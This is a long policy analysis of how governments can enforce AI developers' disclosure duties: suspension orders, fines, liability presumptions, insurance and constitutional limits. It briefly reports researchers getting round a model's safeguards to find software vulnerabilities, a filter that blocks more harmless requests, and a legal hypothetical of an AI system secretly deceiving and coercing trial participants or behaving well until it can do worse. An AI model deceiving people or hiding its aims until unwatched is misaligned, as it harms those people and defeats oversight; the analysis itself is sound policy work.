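A government order to suspend use can take effect quickly. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US government barring foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it had released three days earlier. That same day, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced that the company was disabling both models for every customer.

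Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that made the model identify software vulnerabilities. The government treated this as a threat to national security, so its response was not a penalty for withholding information. It used export controls, which normally restrict what companies may send abroad. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the step unprecedented. The letter required a licence before Anthropic could give any foreign person access, even one of its own employees.

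The order affected far more people than its wording covered, because Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time and Americans lost access too. Mythos 5 had gone only to selected partners for defensive security work, so the order also took a tool away from defenders. A writer at ServeTheHome reported that one software project stopped "in its tracks" because Anthropic's older models were much less accurate at the task. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised businesses to consider whether they needed controls on the nationality of their own AI users.

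Two weeks later, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to what Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that these were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after 19 days offline.

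The pressure produced a quick change. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic maintained that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. If so, the order did little to make the public safer.

The company's finances recovered well. It earned more in the following quarter than in the first two quarters combined, and it sold shares to the public in November. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimated that lifting the order reversed roughly half to three-quarters of the damage in its pessimistic scenarios. But this is weak evidence of what withdrawing an established model would cost, because Fable 5 was three days old, few customers could have come to depend on it, and Anthropic's other models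 stayed available. The risk of another order remained. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reported that the company's prospectus listed government action as a threat to its revenue and reputation.

The order was a poor template for enforcing disclosure, because a company can't end a suspension by complying unless the government tells it what to do. According to Anthropic, the letter did not explain the government's specific concern. The government did not publish the letter either, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that this silence led some people to suspect that the government had singled Anthropic out. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order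 and that the law did not require them to.

### What to suspend

A suspension order can leave a model available to people who already use it. The choice of what to suspend affects who is harmed and how easily an outsider can tell whether the company has complied.

| Target | Who else is hurt | Can outsiders check? | Breach it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of a new model | Few people, since nobody uses it yet | Yes | Missing framework or model report |
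| A model already on sale | Existing customers | Yes | Refusal to comply after a narrower order |
| Use inside the company | Staff, including safety researchers | Only with inspectors | Missing summaries of internal risks |
| New training runs | Few people at first | Only with inspectors | Repeated or deliberate concealment |
| Government contracts | Public agencies that use the model | Yes | False statements to officials |

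Blocking a new release is the best starting point because the model report is due by release day anyway, customers lose nothing they already have, and even a week's delay matters to a developer racing its competitors. The government has already influenced releases informally. DW reported that the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

Suspending internal use would suit California's duty to report on the risks of such use, because a ban on public release would leave those risks in place. A developer that has not sent its quarterly summary could keep selling its older models but could not use its newest one for research. State officials could not tell on their own whether engineers had stopped using it, so enforcing the order would require inspectors or employees who felt safe reporting a breach.

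Stopping new training runs could be very expensive. Anthropic has committed to spend $70 billion on computing and infrastructure over 12 months, or about $190 million a day. If a third of that paid for training, ten idle days would waste about $640 million, although the company could use some of the capacity to serve customers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that the government should be able to block risky training, but stopping training over a late document would be far out of proportion.

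Excluding a developer from government contracts is easy to carry out and doesn't affect private customers. Its force depends on how much the company sells to the state, and the state may lose the best tool for a task. Exclusion is also easy to abuse. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous weapons. In August a judge ruled that this was illegal retaliation for the company's criticism of the administration, according to The Information's *U.S. Judge Orders Pentagon to Rescind Blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one, so the courts have not agreed on the limits.

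### Making the threat believable and fair

The most obvious objection to suspension is that it harms customers. A hospital shouldn't lose a tool it relies on because the tool's developer forgot to file a report. Suspending only new releases at first avoids most of this harm. If the developer still doesn't comply, the state could stop it from signing up new customers, and then withdraw the model from existing customers only after giving them time to switch to another.

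Officials may also never dare to use a very severe power. San Diego's council postponed its own stop-use deadline when it would have switched off hundreds of technologies at once. Developers can anticipate this reluctance. Suppose a company would lose $23 million for each day of suspension. If it sees a 1% chance of a 60-day suspension, its expected cost is about $14 million. A three-day suspension with a 50% chance has an expected cost of about $35 million, and does far less damage if imposed. A short first suspension, with longer ones for companies that still don't comply, is therefore likely to deter more than a long one.

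An automatic trigger would make the threat even more credible. The law could bar a large developer from offering a new model until its report is on file. Officials would not have to decide to act and could not quietly let a favoured company off. New York's ban on operating without a disclosure statement comes close, but the penalty for breaking it is small.

Suspension should be automatic only for breaches that anyone can recognise, such as a missing document. Deciding whether a report is false or a framework is too vague takes judgement, and an official who dislikes a company could always find something inadequate in its report. For these breaches, the state should have to convince a judge before it suspends anything, except in a real emergency.

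Anthropic's response to the June order suggests similar limits. The company accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It had an obvious interest in saying so, but the principle is sound. For a disclosure duty, it would mean publishing an order that lists the missing information and exactly what will end the suspension.

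American securities law already has a workable time limit. The SEC can halt trading in a company's shares without a hearing, but each halt can last no more than ten business days. It has often used this power when a company stopped filing reports. The SEC once renewed such orders repeatedly, keeping one company's shares from trading for more than a year. In *SEC v. Sloan* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that it could not do this without new grounds. An AI law could copy the limit, so that an emergency suspension lapses after ten business days unless a judge extends it. The company could also file the disputed document under protest and resume sales while the court decides whether the document was required. Under this limit, the government would have had to defend the June order before a judge by 26 June or let it expire.

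## Shifting liability onto those who fail to disclose

A liability shift makes it easier to hold a company liable for harm if it failed to disclose. Injured people bring the case and a court applies the rule, so no regulator is needed, whereas suspensions and fines depend on officials who are willing to act.

The idea is centuries old. In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a London goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones. The goldsmith would not produce them in court, so the judge told the jury to assume they were of the finest quality and set damages accordingly. If the stones were worth less, the goldsmith could have reduced the damages by producing them.

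Modern versions of the rule vary in strength, from weakest to strongest:

| Rule | Effect of failing to disclose | How the company can still win |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse inference | The jury may assume that missing evidence was unfavourable | Persuade the jury otherwise |
| Breach of statute as proof of negligence | The court treats the breach as carelessness | Show an excuse, or that the breach did not cause the harm |
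| Rebuttable presumption | The court must treat the product as defective, or as the cause of the harm, unless the company disproves it | Disprove it |
| Loss of a safe harbour or damages cap | The company loses protection that disclosure would have earned | Defend the case under the ordinary rules |
| Strict liability | The company pays even if it was careful | Show that its product was not defective or did not cause the harm |

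The order is approximate. For example, losing a damages cap can cost a company more than facing a presumption it has strong evidence to rebut.

In American federal courts, a judge can tell jurors to assume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the party that lost them only if that party meant to keep them from the other side. This rule doesn't cover a developer that never wrote down a worrying test result, because no record was lost. Transparency duties help because they require companies to create documents that a court can later ask for.

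California courts presume that a defendant was negligent if it broke a law meant to protect people like the victim from the kind of injury they suffered, and the violation caused that injury. A victim would struggle to show that a missing model report caused a cyberattack, because somebody would have had to read the report and act on it in time to prevent the attack. It would be much easier to link the attack to the developer's failure to use a safeguard it had promised in its framework.

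### The EU's new product liability rules

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective software, including AI, even if they were not careless. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Products placed on the market earlier stay under the previous directive from 1985.

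A case in which the company withholds evidence would go as follows:

1. The injured person presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible.
2. Under Article 9, the court orders the company to disclose relevant evidence that it holds. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the judge can protect trade secrets.
3. If the company does not comply, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective.
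4. The injured person still has to prove the damage and its link to the defect. Once the defect is established, the court presumes the link if the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes.
5. The company can rebut either presumption, for example with test results showing that the model reliably refused the kind of request that led to the harm.

The court must also presume a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use, or if it did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. A lawyer could argue that the AI Act's duty to reduce systemic risk is such a requirement. The argument would be weaker for a late incident report, because such a report is only due after something has gone wrong. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the injured person only needs to show that a defect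 or a causal link is likely.

A company can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific knowledge available while the product was under its control. This standard is objective, so a developer cannot qualify for the defence simply by declining to run a well-known safety test. That partly offsets the incentive not to look for bad results.

However, the directive has large gaps for frontier AI. Article 9 applies only after someone sues, so a developer doesn't face a presumption merely because it has published nothing for years. The claimant also needs some evidence at the start, which is hard to find if the developer has disclosed nothing.

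Only individuals can claim under these rules, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of non-professional data. If an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down a hospital, injured patients might have a claim, but the hospital could not claim for its ruined computers. Hugging Face, as a company, could not have used the rules against OpenAI in July 2026. OpenAI could also have argued that it had never placed the experimental models on the market.

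### Which countries are ready

A directive takes effect through national laws, and many EU members are late in passing them. Around August 2026, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished and twelve other countries as having draft laws. Seven more had taken first steps, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress.

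Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Sweden will probably be a few weeks late, since the bill backed by a parliamentary committee would apply from 1 January 2027 (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026). Austria is further behind, as its government had not sent parliament a bill by 4 December (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

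If a country misses the deadline for putting the directive into national law, people injured there cannot rely on the directive against a private company. Judges must still interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can, and the injured person may be able to claim compensation from the state. National laws will also differ. Reed Smith noted that Finland and Sweden had proposed a less demanding test than "excessive difficulties", which could make the presumptions easier to obtain there, though a court might find that this conflicts with the directive.

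### The directive that the Commission withdrew

In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for cases based on fault. It would have covered victims and losses that the product rules leave out, such as a company's losses or discrimination by a hiring tool. A court could have ordered the provider of a high-risk AI system to disclose evidence even before anyone sued. If the provider refused, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care, and in some cases that the breach had led to the system's harmful output.

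The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). It also saw no prospect of agreement between governments and the European Parliament. Industry groups had argued that the proposal duplicated the AI Act and the new product rules. This is partly true for injured consumers, but companies and victims of discrimination lost a remedy that neither law replaces.

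Parliament declined to challenge the withdrawal, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why insurers may unwittingly become AI safety champions*, but members were still arguing about it in October 2026. Socialist and Green members called for new liability rules, and Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted them to cover testing and development, which would address cases like the Hugging Face attack. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, replied that the AI Act already gave Europe a full rulebook. But the Act's fines go to public authorities and don't compensate victims.

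### What a presumption is worth

Suppose courts had to presume a defect whenever a developer failed to publish a required test result. If a victim with a $500 million claim had a 20% chance of winning without the presumption and a 60% chance with it, failing to publish would raise the developer's expected loss from $100 million to $300 million.

A company that hides a flaw faces the presumption's $200 million cost only if the flaw harms someone and the victim traces the harm to the model. If the chance of both is 5%, the presumption adds $10 million to the expected cost of staying silent. In the earlier example, publishing a bad test result cost a company $50 million in sales, so the presumption would outweigh that loss only if the chance of both were above 25%.

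Delay weakens it further. At an 8% annual return, $200 million paid in ten years costs the company about $93 million today.

A company in court must also decide whether to obey a disclosure order, and its choice depends on what its records contain. The table is based on the assumption that the victim has a 60% chance of winning if the company refuses.

| The victim's chance of winning if the company discloses | Expected cost of disclosing | Expected cost of refusing |
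|---|---|---|
| 10% (reassuring records) | $50 million | $300 million |
| 40% (mixed records) | $200 million | $300 million |
| 90% (damning records) | $450 million | $300 million |

The company with damning records saves $150 million by refusing to disclose them, so the presumption fails in the case where disclosure matters most. Judges could reduce the problem by making the presumption very hard to rebut after a deliberate refusal. If only companies with damning records refuse, a refusal is strong evidence of a defect, much as silence was in the unravelling argument. American federal judges can go further and rule against a party that disobeys a disclosure order.

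### Protection in return for disclosure

Some American proposals would instead protect companies from lawsuits if they disclose. Illinois Senate Bill 3444, introduced in February 2026, would have shielded frontier developers from liability for "critical harms" (PPC Land, *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*, 2026). According to BillTrack50's summary, a developer would have qualified only if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report.

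Such a shield could be a much stronger incentive to publish than a $1 million fine. If a developer has a 5% chance of causing traceable harm, and then a 20% chance of losing a $500 million claim, the shield is worth $5 million to it. But the developer can qualify by publishing a weak protocol, and afterwards it has less reason to be careful. Victims of ordinary carelessness would bear their own losses.

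Experts told Fortune (2026) in April that the bill was unlikely to pass. Anthropic backed a rival bill, SB 3261, which would have required safety plans and incident reports and made developers liable for certain harms to children. The law Illinois enacted in July relies on fines and audits. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, according to Stanciuc.

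US Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed the RISE Act in June 2025. It would have protected developers from some suits over errors made when professionals such as doctors use their products, if the developers published a model card and the instructions that shape the model's behaviour. Other proposals would reward certification instead. California's SB 813 would have given developers certified by private bodies a legal advantage in suits over injury or property damage. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, suggests a federal scheme modelled on the SAFETY Act of 2002, which limits liability for approved anti-terrorism products.

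A safer approach would give developers a smaller benefit in return for disclosure. For example, a developer that published its results on time could avoid the presumption that its system was defective but still face ordinary liability claims. It would then have a reason both to publish its results and to fix any problems it found.

### Suits over missing warnings

American law already penalises some nondisclosure through failure-to-warn claims. In California, a manufacturer can be liable for not warning users of a danger that it knew about, or that experts could have known about, when it supplied the product. The victim must also show that the missing warning contributed to the harm. Some other states help victims by presuming that users would have followed an adequate warning.

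In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT sued OpenAI in San Francisco. They allege that ChatGPT was defective and that OpenAI failed to warn of its dangers. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that the chatbot repeatedly directed the teenager to sources of help. More families have since filed similar suits. In an earlier case, against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida treated the chatbot app as a product and let the main claims proceed, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before trial.

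Software companies have traditionally relied on contracts in which customers accept the product "as is". Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* observes that courts threw out such terms for physical products decades ago but not for software. These contracts offer little protection against claims by people who never agreed to them.

But a warning that helps a user or parent decide what to do may not help a stranger. A hospital cannot protect itself just because a developer's website says that its model is good at hacking. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) point out in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that the victim may not even know that the attacker used AI. Failure-to-warn claims therefore suit harms to users better than the catastrophes that SB 53 targets.

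### Harms too large to pay for

In a 1986 paper, Steven Shavell described the "judgment-proof problem", in which liability gives a company too little reason to prevent harms larger than its assets because it cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose a model has a 0.2% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion. The expected harm is $2 billion. If the developer has $20 billion in assets, its expected loss is at most $40 million, so it would refuse to spend $100 million on a safeguard that removed the risk. A presumption makes no difference here, because the developer could not lose more than $20 billion even if it were certain to be defeated in court.

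In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes making companies pay for the risk of a catastrophe before it happens. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial and secretly deceives and coerces people into taking part. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that deploying the system created a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. Weil would add the expected harm from that catastrophe, $2 billion, as punitive damages, so each participant would receive an extra $20 million.

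This would require a large change in the law. American courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness. The damages here would also be 200 times the compensation, and in 2003 the Supreme Court said that few awards above nine times the compensation would be constitutional. Weil argues that state courts or legislatures could drop the need for malice and that some precedents support high multiples. But a state cannot override the constitutional limit, so that limit may be the harder obstacle.

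The damages also depend on the estimated chance of catastrophe, which nobody can measure well. If the jury put it at 0.02%, the award would fall from $2 billion to $200 million. Weil responds that regulators have to make similar estimates earlier, while a jury can study how the system failed. Courts could improve the estimate by presuming the higher probability when a developer had withheld its test results, which would also give developers a reason to disclose them.

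Near misses might also be too rare. If a risky deployment led to a compensable near miss only one time in ten, the award would have to be $20 billion to deter as much as a certain charge of $2 billion. An award that large could bankrupt the developer, and the judgment-proof problem would return. Noema's *Your AI breaks it you buy it* also raises the possibility that an AI system might behave well until it could do something much worse, and so give no warning.

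Companies might also learn to prevent small, embarrassing failures without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil concedes this in a discussion under *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, and wants damages to depend heavily on whether preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk. That is sensible, but the jury would have to estimate this effect as well.

In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) acknowledges other gaps. Courts may be unable to collect from foreign developers with few local assets, and the prospect of damages has little influence on government officials. Liability also cannot realistically cover indirect harms, such as those that follow when a developer publishes research that pushes rivals to take more risks.

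### Making developers buy insurance

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. A developer could not deploy a model unless it persuaded an insurer to cover it or raised enough capital to insure itself. This would partly solve the problem of delay, because the developer would pay for the risk from the first day. It would also give the insurer a reason to demand information that the public never sees.

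Insurers, however, are currently cutting back their cover for AI-related damage. CSIS reports that state regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude such damage from corporate policies. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover, less than the $500 million claim in the example above. Specialist AI policies usually cover at most $25 million to $50 million.

Even willing insurers may not make AI safer. Schwarcz and Wolff base their doubts on cyber insurance, where companies long kept most attacks secret and insurers lacked the data to price them. Insurers relied on questionnaires that missed technical details and set most premiums by revenue or industry, so a company that improved its security often paid no less. After an unexpected wave of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, they doubled or tripled many premiums. Some of the lawyers that insurers supplied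 to oversee investigations discouraged written findings about which safeguards had failed, in case a plaintiff obtained them.

Compulsory AI insurance could therefore produce more secrecy unless the law also required companies to report incidents. This is why Schwarcz and Wolff prefer SB 53's focus on reporting, which can build up the data insurers need. But reporting doesn't replace liability. According to comments in the Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), insurance probably won't work without liability, because a company that expects to owe nothing has little reason to buy cover or make its model safer to get a lower premium.

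A narrower insurance requirement might be more practical. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) favours a "narrow, deep" mandate over a "broad, shallow" one. For frontier AI, this suggests requiring high cover for a few kinds of catastrophe. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes that developers insure one another through a jointly owned, non-profit insurer and sell some of the risk to investors through catastrophe bonds. Developers would then have a financial interest in their rivals' safety and in finding out what those rivals had concealed. But they might be reluctant to share sensitive test results with competitors, so the insurer would need independent staff to review the results.

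Any private scheme will cover losses only up to a limit, and CSIS and Weil disagree over who should pay the rest. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop like the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which capped nuclear operators' liability and required them to buy insurance up to the cap. Weil objects that this would spare AI developers the cost of the worst outcomes when nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems safe. If Congress creates a backstop, the government could pay victims in full and then recover the money from any developer that had concealed the danger, up to the company's total assets.

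## Combining penalties and staying within the law

Fines, suspensions and liability presumptions each work against only some breaches, so a regulator needs several of them and a rule for choosing among them. The best-known rule comes from *Responsive Regulation* (1992), in which the law professor Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite drew on case studies and game theory to argue that regulators should start with persuasion and become harsher only if a company refuses to cooperate.

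### The enforcement pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite arranged sanctions in a pyramid, with the mildest at the bottom:

1. persuasion
2. a warning letter
3. a civil penalty
4. a criminal penalty
5. suspension of the company's licence
6. permanent loss of the licence

The pyramid narrows because regulators should need each step less often than the one below it. If the company starts to comply, the regulator moves back down.

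Companies take the earlier steps seriously because a severe one can follow. Suppose a company gains $17 million by staying silent, and the worst that can follow a warning letter is a $1 million fine. The company will ignore the letter. If it could lose its licence by continuing to refuse, it would do much better to comply when the letter arrives. But a regulator that has only the severe step may not dare to use it over a small breach.

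*Responsive regulation (2)* (2020) quotes Braithwaite's view that the theory caught on because it made sense of conflicting evidence that punishment and persuasion each sometimes work and sometimes backfire. A regulator often can't tell whether a company has forgotten a deadline or is hiding something until it sees how the company responds to a letter.

The pyramid is well known, but the evidence for it is limited. *Responsive regulation (1)* (2020), from the same review of the research, found that only 65 of 1,012 journal articles assessed how well the approach performed, and only 30 of those observed its performance directly. *Responsive regulation*, a page on Braithwaite's website, cites as support a 2016 review by Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues, which concluded that a mix of measures would probably do the most to deter corporate crime. This is a good reason to have several sanctions,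 but it doesn't show that regulators should always use the mildest first.

The record on disclosure is mixed too. Warning letters got most British employers and American trial sponsors with overdue reports to file them, even though neither regulator ever imposed a fine. But at American paper mills, fines reduced pollution while milder sanctions had no detectable effect.

Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really responsive regulation*, object that climbing the enforcement pyramid step by step may not be feasible when the risk is catastrophic, so a regulator may have to start near the top. *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* considers the risk that escalating sanctions could affect people's moral support for the law. Baldwin and Black's objection matters more for AI, because officials may have only hours to respond to a dangerous incident.

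### An illustration: one missed incident report

Larkfield, a fictional developer, has $20 billion in annual revenue. One of its models breaks into a supplier's network, the supplier tells state officials, and Larkfield misses its deadline for reporting the incident. Day 1 is the first day after that deadline. No existing law sets the dates or amounts in the sequence below.

- **Day 1:** officials publish a notice that names Larkfield and the missing report.
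- **From day 15:** Larkfield owes a daily fine of 0.005% of its annual worldwide turnover, or $1 million, up to a total of 3% of turnover.
- **From day 45:** Larkfield may not release new models until it files the report. Its next model is ready and would have earned $4 million a day in profit.
- **Throughout:** if related harm occurs while the report is missing, courts presume that Larkfield is liable unless it proves otherwise. Each day brings a 0.05% chance of such harm, and the presumption would then add $200 million to Larkfield's expected loss in court. On average, that costs it $100,000 a day.

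| Larkfield files at the end of | Fine | Lost profit | Expected cost of the presumption | Total cost of silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | $0 | $0 | $0.1 million | $0.1 million |
| Day 15 | $1 million | $0 | $1.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Day 45 | $31 million | $4 million | $4.5 million | $39.5 million |
| Day 90 | $76 million | $184 million | $9 million | $269 million |

The total passes $17 million on day 29, so a company that gained that much by staying silent would do better to file before then. Under SB 53, Larkfield would owe at most $1 million for a single violation, whether it filed on day 2 or day 200. The table doesn't include a dollar value for the public notice, although embarrassment alone may persuade many companies to report.

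The sequence depends on officials knowing about the incident. If they don't, they cannot publish a notice or suspend anything, and the fine deters Larkfield only if it covers the time before discovery. Suppose Larkfield hides the incident and has a 10% chance of being found out on day 200. If the daily fine started only after officials wrote to Larkfield, it could file at once and pay nothing. If the fine had been growing since day 15, Larkfield would owe $186 million, making its expected fine $18.6 million, slightly more than it gained. With a 5% chance of discovery, the expected fine would be half that, and hiding the incident would be profitable again.

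Other breaches call for different treatment:

| Breach | Treatment | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Late report: Larkfield files on day 20, before anyone else has alerted officials | Six days of fines, less 90% for reporting itself | $600,000 |
| False report: Larkfield files on time but leaves out the break-in, and an employee exposes this on day 100 | 86 days of fines, doubled; a judge decides whether to suspend releases | $172 million |
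| Honest mistake: Larkfield files on time, discovers that it understated the damage and corrects the report on day 10 | No fine, suspension or presumption | $0 |

If Larkfield confesses, the 90% discount means it pays 10% of the fine. This is no more than it could expect to pay for the same days if it stayed silent, because the chance of discovery is 10%. Doubling the fine for a false report raises the expected fine from $8.6 million to $17.2 million at the same chance of discovery, which is just more than the gain.

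Two weeks without a fine would be far too long if people were in immediate danger. For incidents with a 24-hour deadline, the fine should start on day 1, and officials should be able to ask a judge for a suspension the same day.

### What states can make companies say

The First Amendment limits the American government's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them. If a court strikes down a disclosure duty, the penalties for breaking it go too. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests that courts use:

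| Test | Speech it covers | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Most speech whose content the law dictates | A compelling interest, and a law narrowly tailored to it |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Commercial speech | A substantial interest that the law directly advances, without going further than necessary |
| *Zauderer* review, named after a 1985 Supreme Court case | Commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial | A reasonable link to a substantial interest, without an undue burden |

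A case can depend almost entirely on which test the judges choose, because most disclosure laws survive *Zauderer* review and few laws survive strict scrutiny.

California learned this from its social media law, AB 587, which required large platforms to report twice a year on whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation. A platform that omitted or misrepresented required information could owe up to $15,000 per violation per day. A trial judge applied *Zauderer* and let the law stand. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, applied strict scrutiny to the requirement to report on these categories and ordered the judge to block it.

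The state had argued that AB 587 was only a transparency measure, but the judges replied that the relevant question was "transparency into what?" They wrote that a platform's existing policies might be commercial speech, but that its opinions about those policies and its reasons for them were different. In 2025 California conceded that the disputed provisions were unconstitutional and agreed to pay X almost $350,000 in legal fees, according to Courthouse News' *X Corp., California reach agreement in free speech case* (2025).

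The same appeals court has since been clearer about which disclosures a state can require, in a case about climate reporting. On 9 November 2026 it let California keep requiring large companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) explains that the majority treated these reports as factual commercial speech. The majority found it probably unconstitutional to require companies to report emissions from their suppliers and customers, or to publish an assessment of climate-related financial risk. It thought the risk assessments demanded subjective judgements on a contested question. The ruling is preliminary, one judge partly dissented, and a larger panel or the Supreme Court could still review it.

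The first major test for AI is xAI's challenge to AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The company argues that the law compels it to speak, takes its trade secrets and is too vague. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal applied intermediate scrutiny and refused to block the law, but warned that xAI might still win its free speech claim. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November. The duty remains in force during the appeal.

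Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for xAI could also undermine SB 53 and the laws in New York and Illinois. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer whose organisation filed a brief supporting California, told Transformer he expected the court to lean towards the state. The climate ruling seems to help California too, because what data a company trains on is a fact about its own operations.

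Under this reasoning, SB 53's incident reports should be fairly safe, since they state what happened and go to a government office in confidence. Test results are also facts about a company's product. The summaries of catastrophic risk assessments are more open to challenge, because they require a developer to judge how likely its model is to cause a disaster. The Ninth Circuit has blocked a California law that made online services report on the risks their products posed to children. SB 53's requirement to justify changes to a framework could also be vulnerable, given what the court said about a platform's reasons for its policies.

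Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts about a particular product rather than judgements. An AI law could require the name of each test, the number of runs and the result, and leave readers to decide how dangerous the model is. This would also make it easier to prove that a report is false. Legislators should also gather evidence that disclosure works. In the climate case, the court credited studies which found that mandatory reporting had cut emissions by about 7% to 8%, but AI laws are too new to have a comparable record.

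### Federal challenges to state laws

Congress can override state law, a power lawyers call pre-emption. The president can't do this by order alone, but Donald Trump's executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list "onerous" ones by 11 March 2026. The only state law the order named was Colorado's, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The Commerce Department missed its deadline and still hadn't published the list when Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* appeared that spring.

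In April the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado over its law on discrimination by AI systems, arguing that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. This appeared to be the government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*. The equal protection argument would not work against SB 53, which doesn't regulate discrimination. The government would have to argue something else, such as that SB 53 violates free speech or unduly burdens trade between states.

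Congress poses a greater threat to the state laws, though it could also replace them with stronger rules. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). After seven weeks of consultation, they narrowed that provision and introduced the FRONTIER Act, Capitol Releases reported. The bill would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo independent audits and report critical safety incidents to a new Commerce Department official.

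The FRONTIER Act's penalties would be much heavier than those in California's SB 53. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) gives a maximum of $1 million per violation per day, whereas SB 53 leaves open whether penalties are counted daily. The US Attorney General and state attorneys general who opted in could enforce the bill, so enforcement would not depend entirely on one administration's willingness to act.

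The Commerce Secretary could also suspend or restrict a developer's activities if there was an imminent catastrophic risk. According to PolicyRisk, which appears to describe the same bill (H.R. 9925), a provisional order could lapse after about 45 days, and a final order would generally last up to 90 days and could be renewed. Breaking such an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

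*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that senators were negotiating a separate bill in September that would override state laws and let the government block the release of unsafe models. A developer could challenge a block in federal court. If Congress overrides state laws without imposing its own reporting duties, developers will have to disclose less than they do now.

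### Excessive fines and the right to a hearing

The Constitution also prohibits excessive fines. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), a traveller tried to leave the country with $357,144 in lawful cash without declaring it, and the government wanted to keep all of it. The Supreme Court ruled that taking all of it would be grossly disproportionate, partly because his failure to declare it had deprived the government only of the information that the money was leaving.

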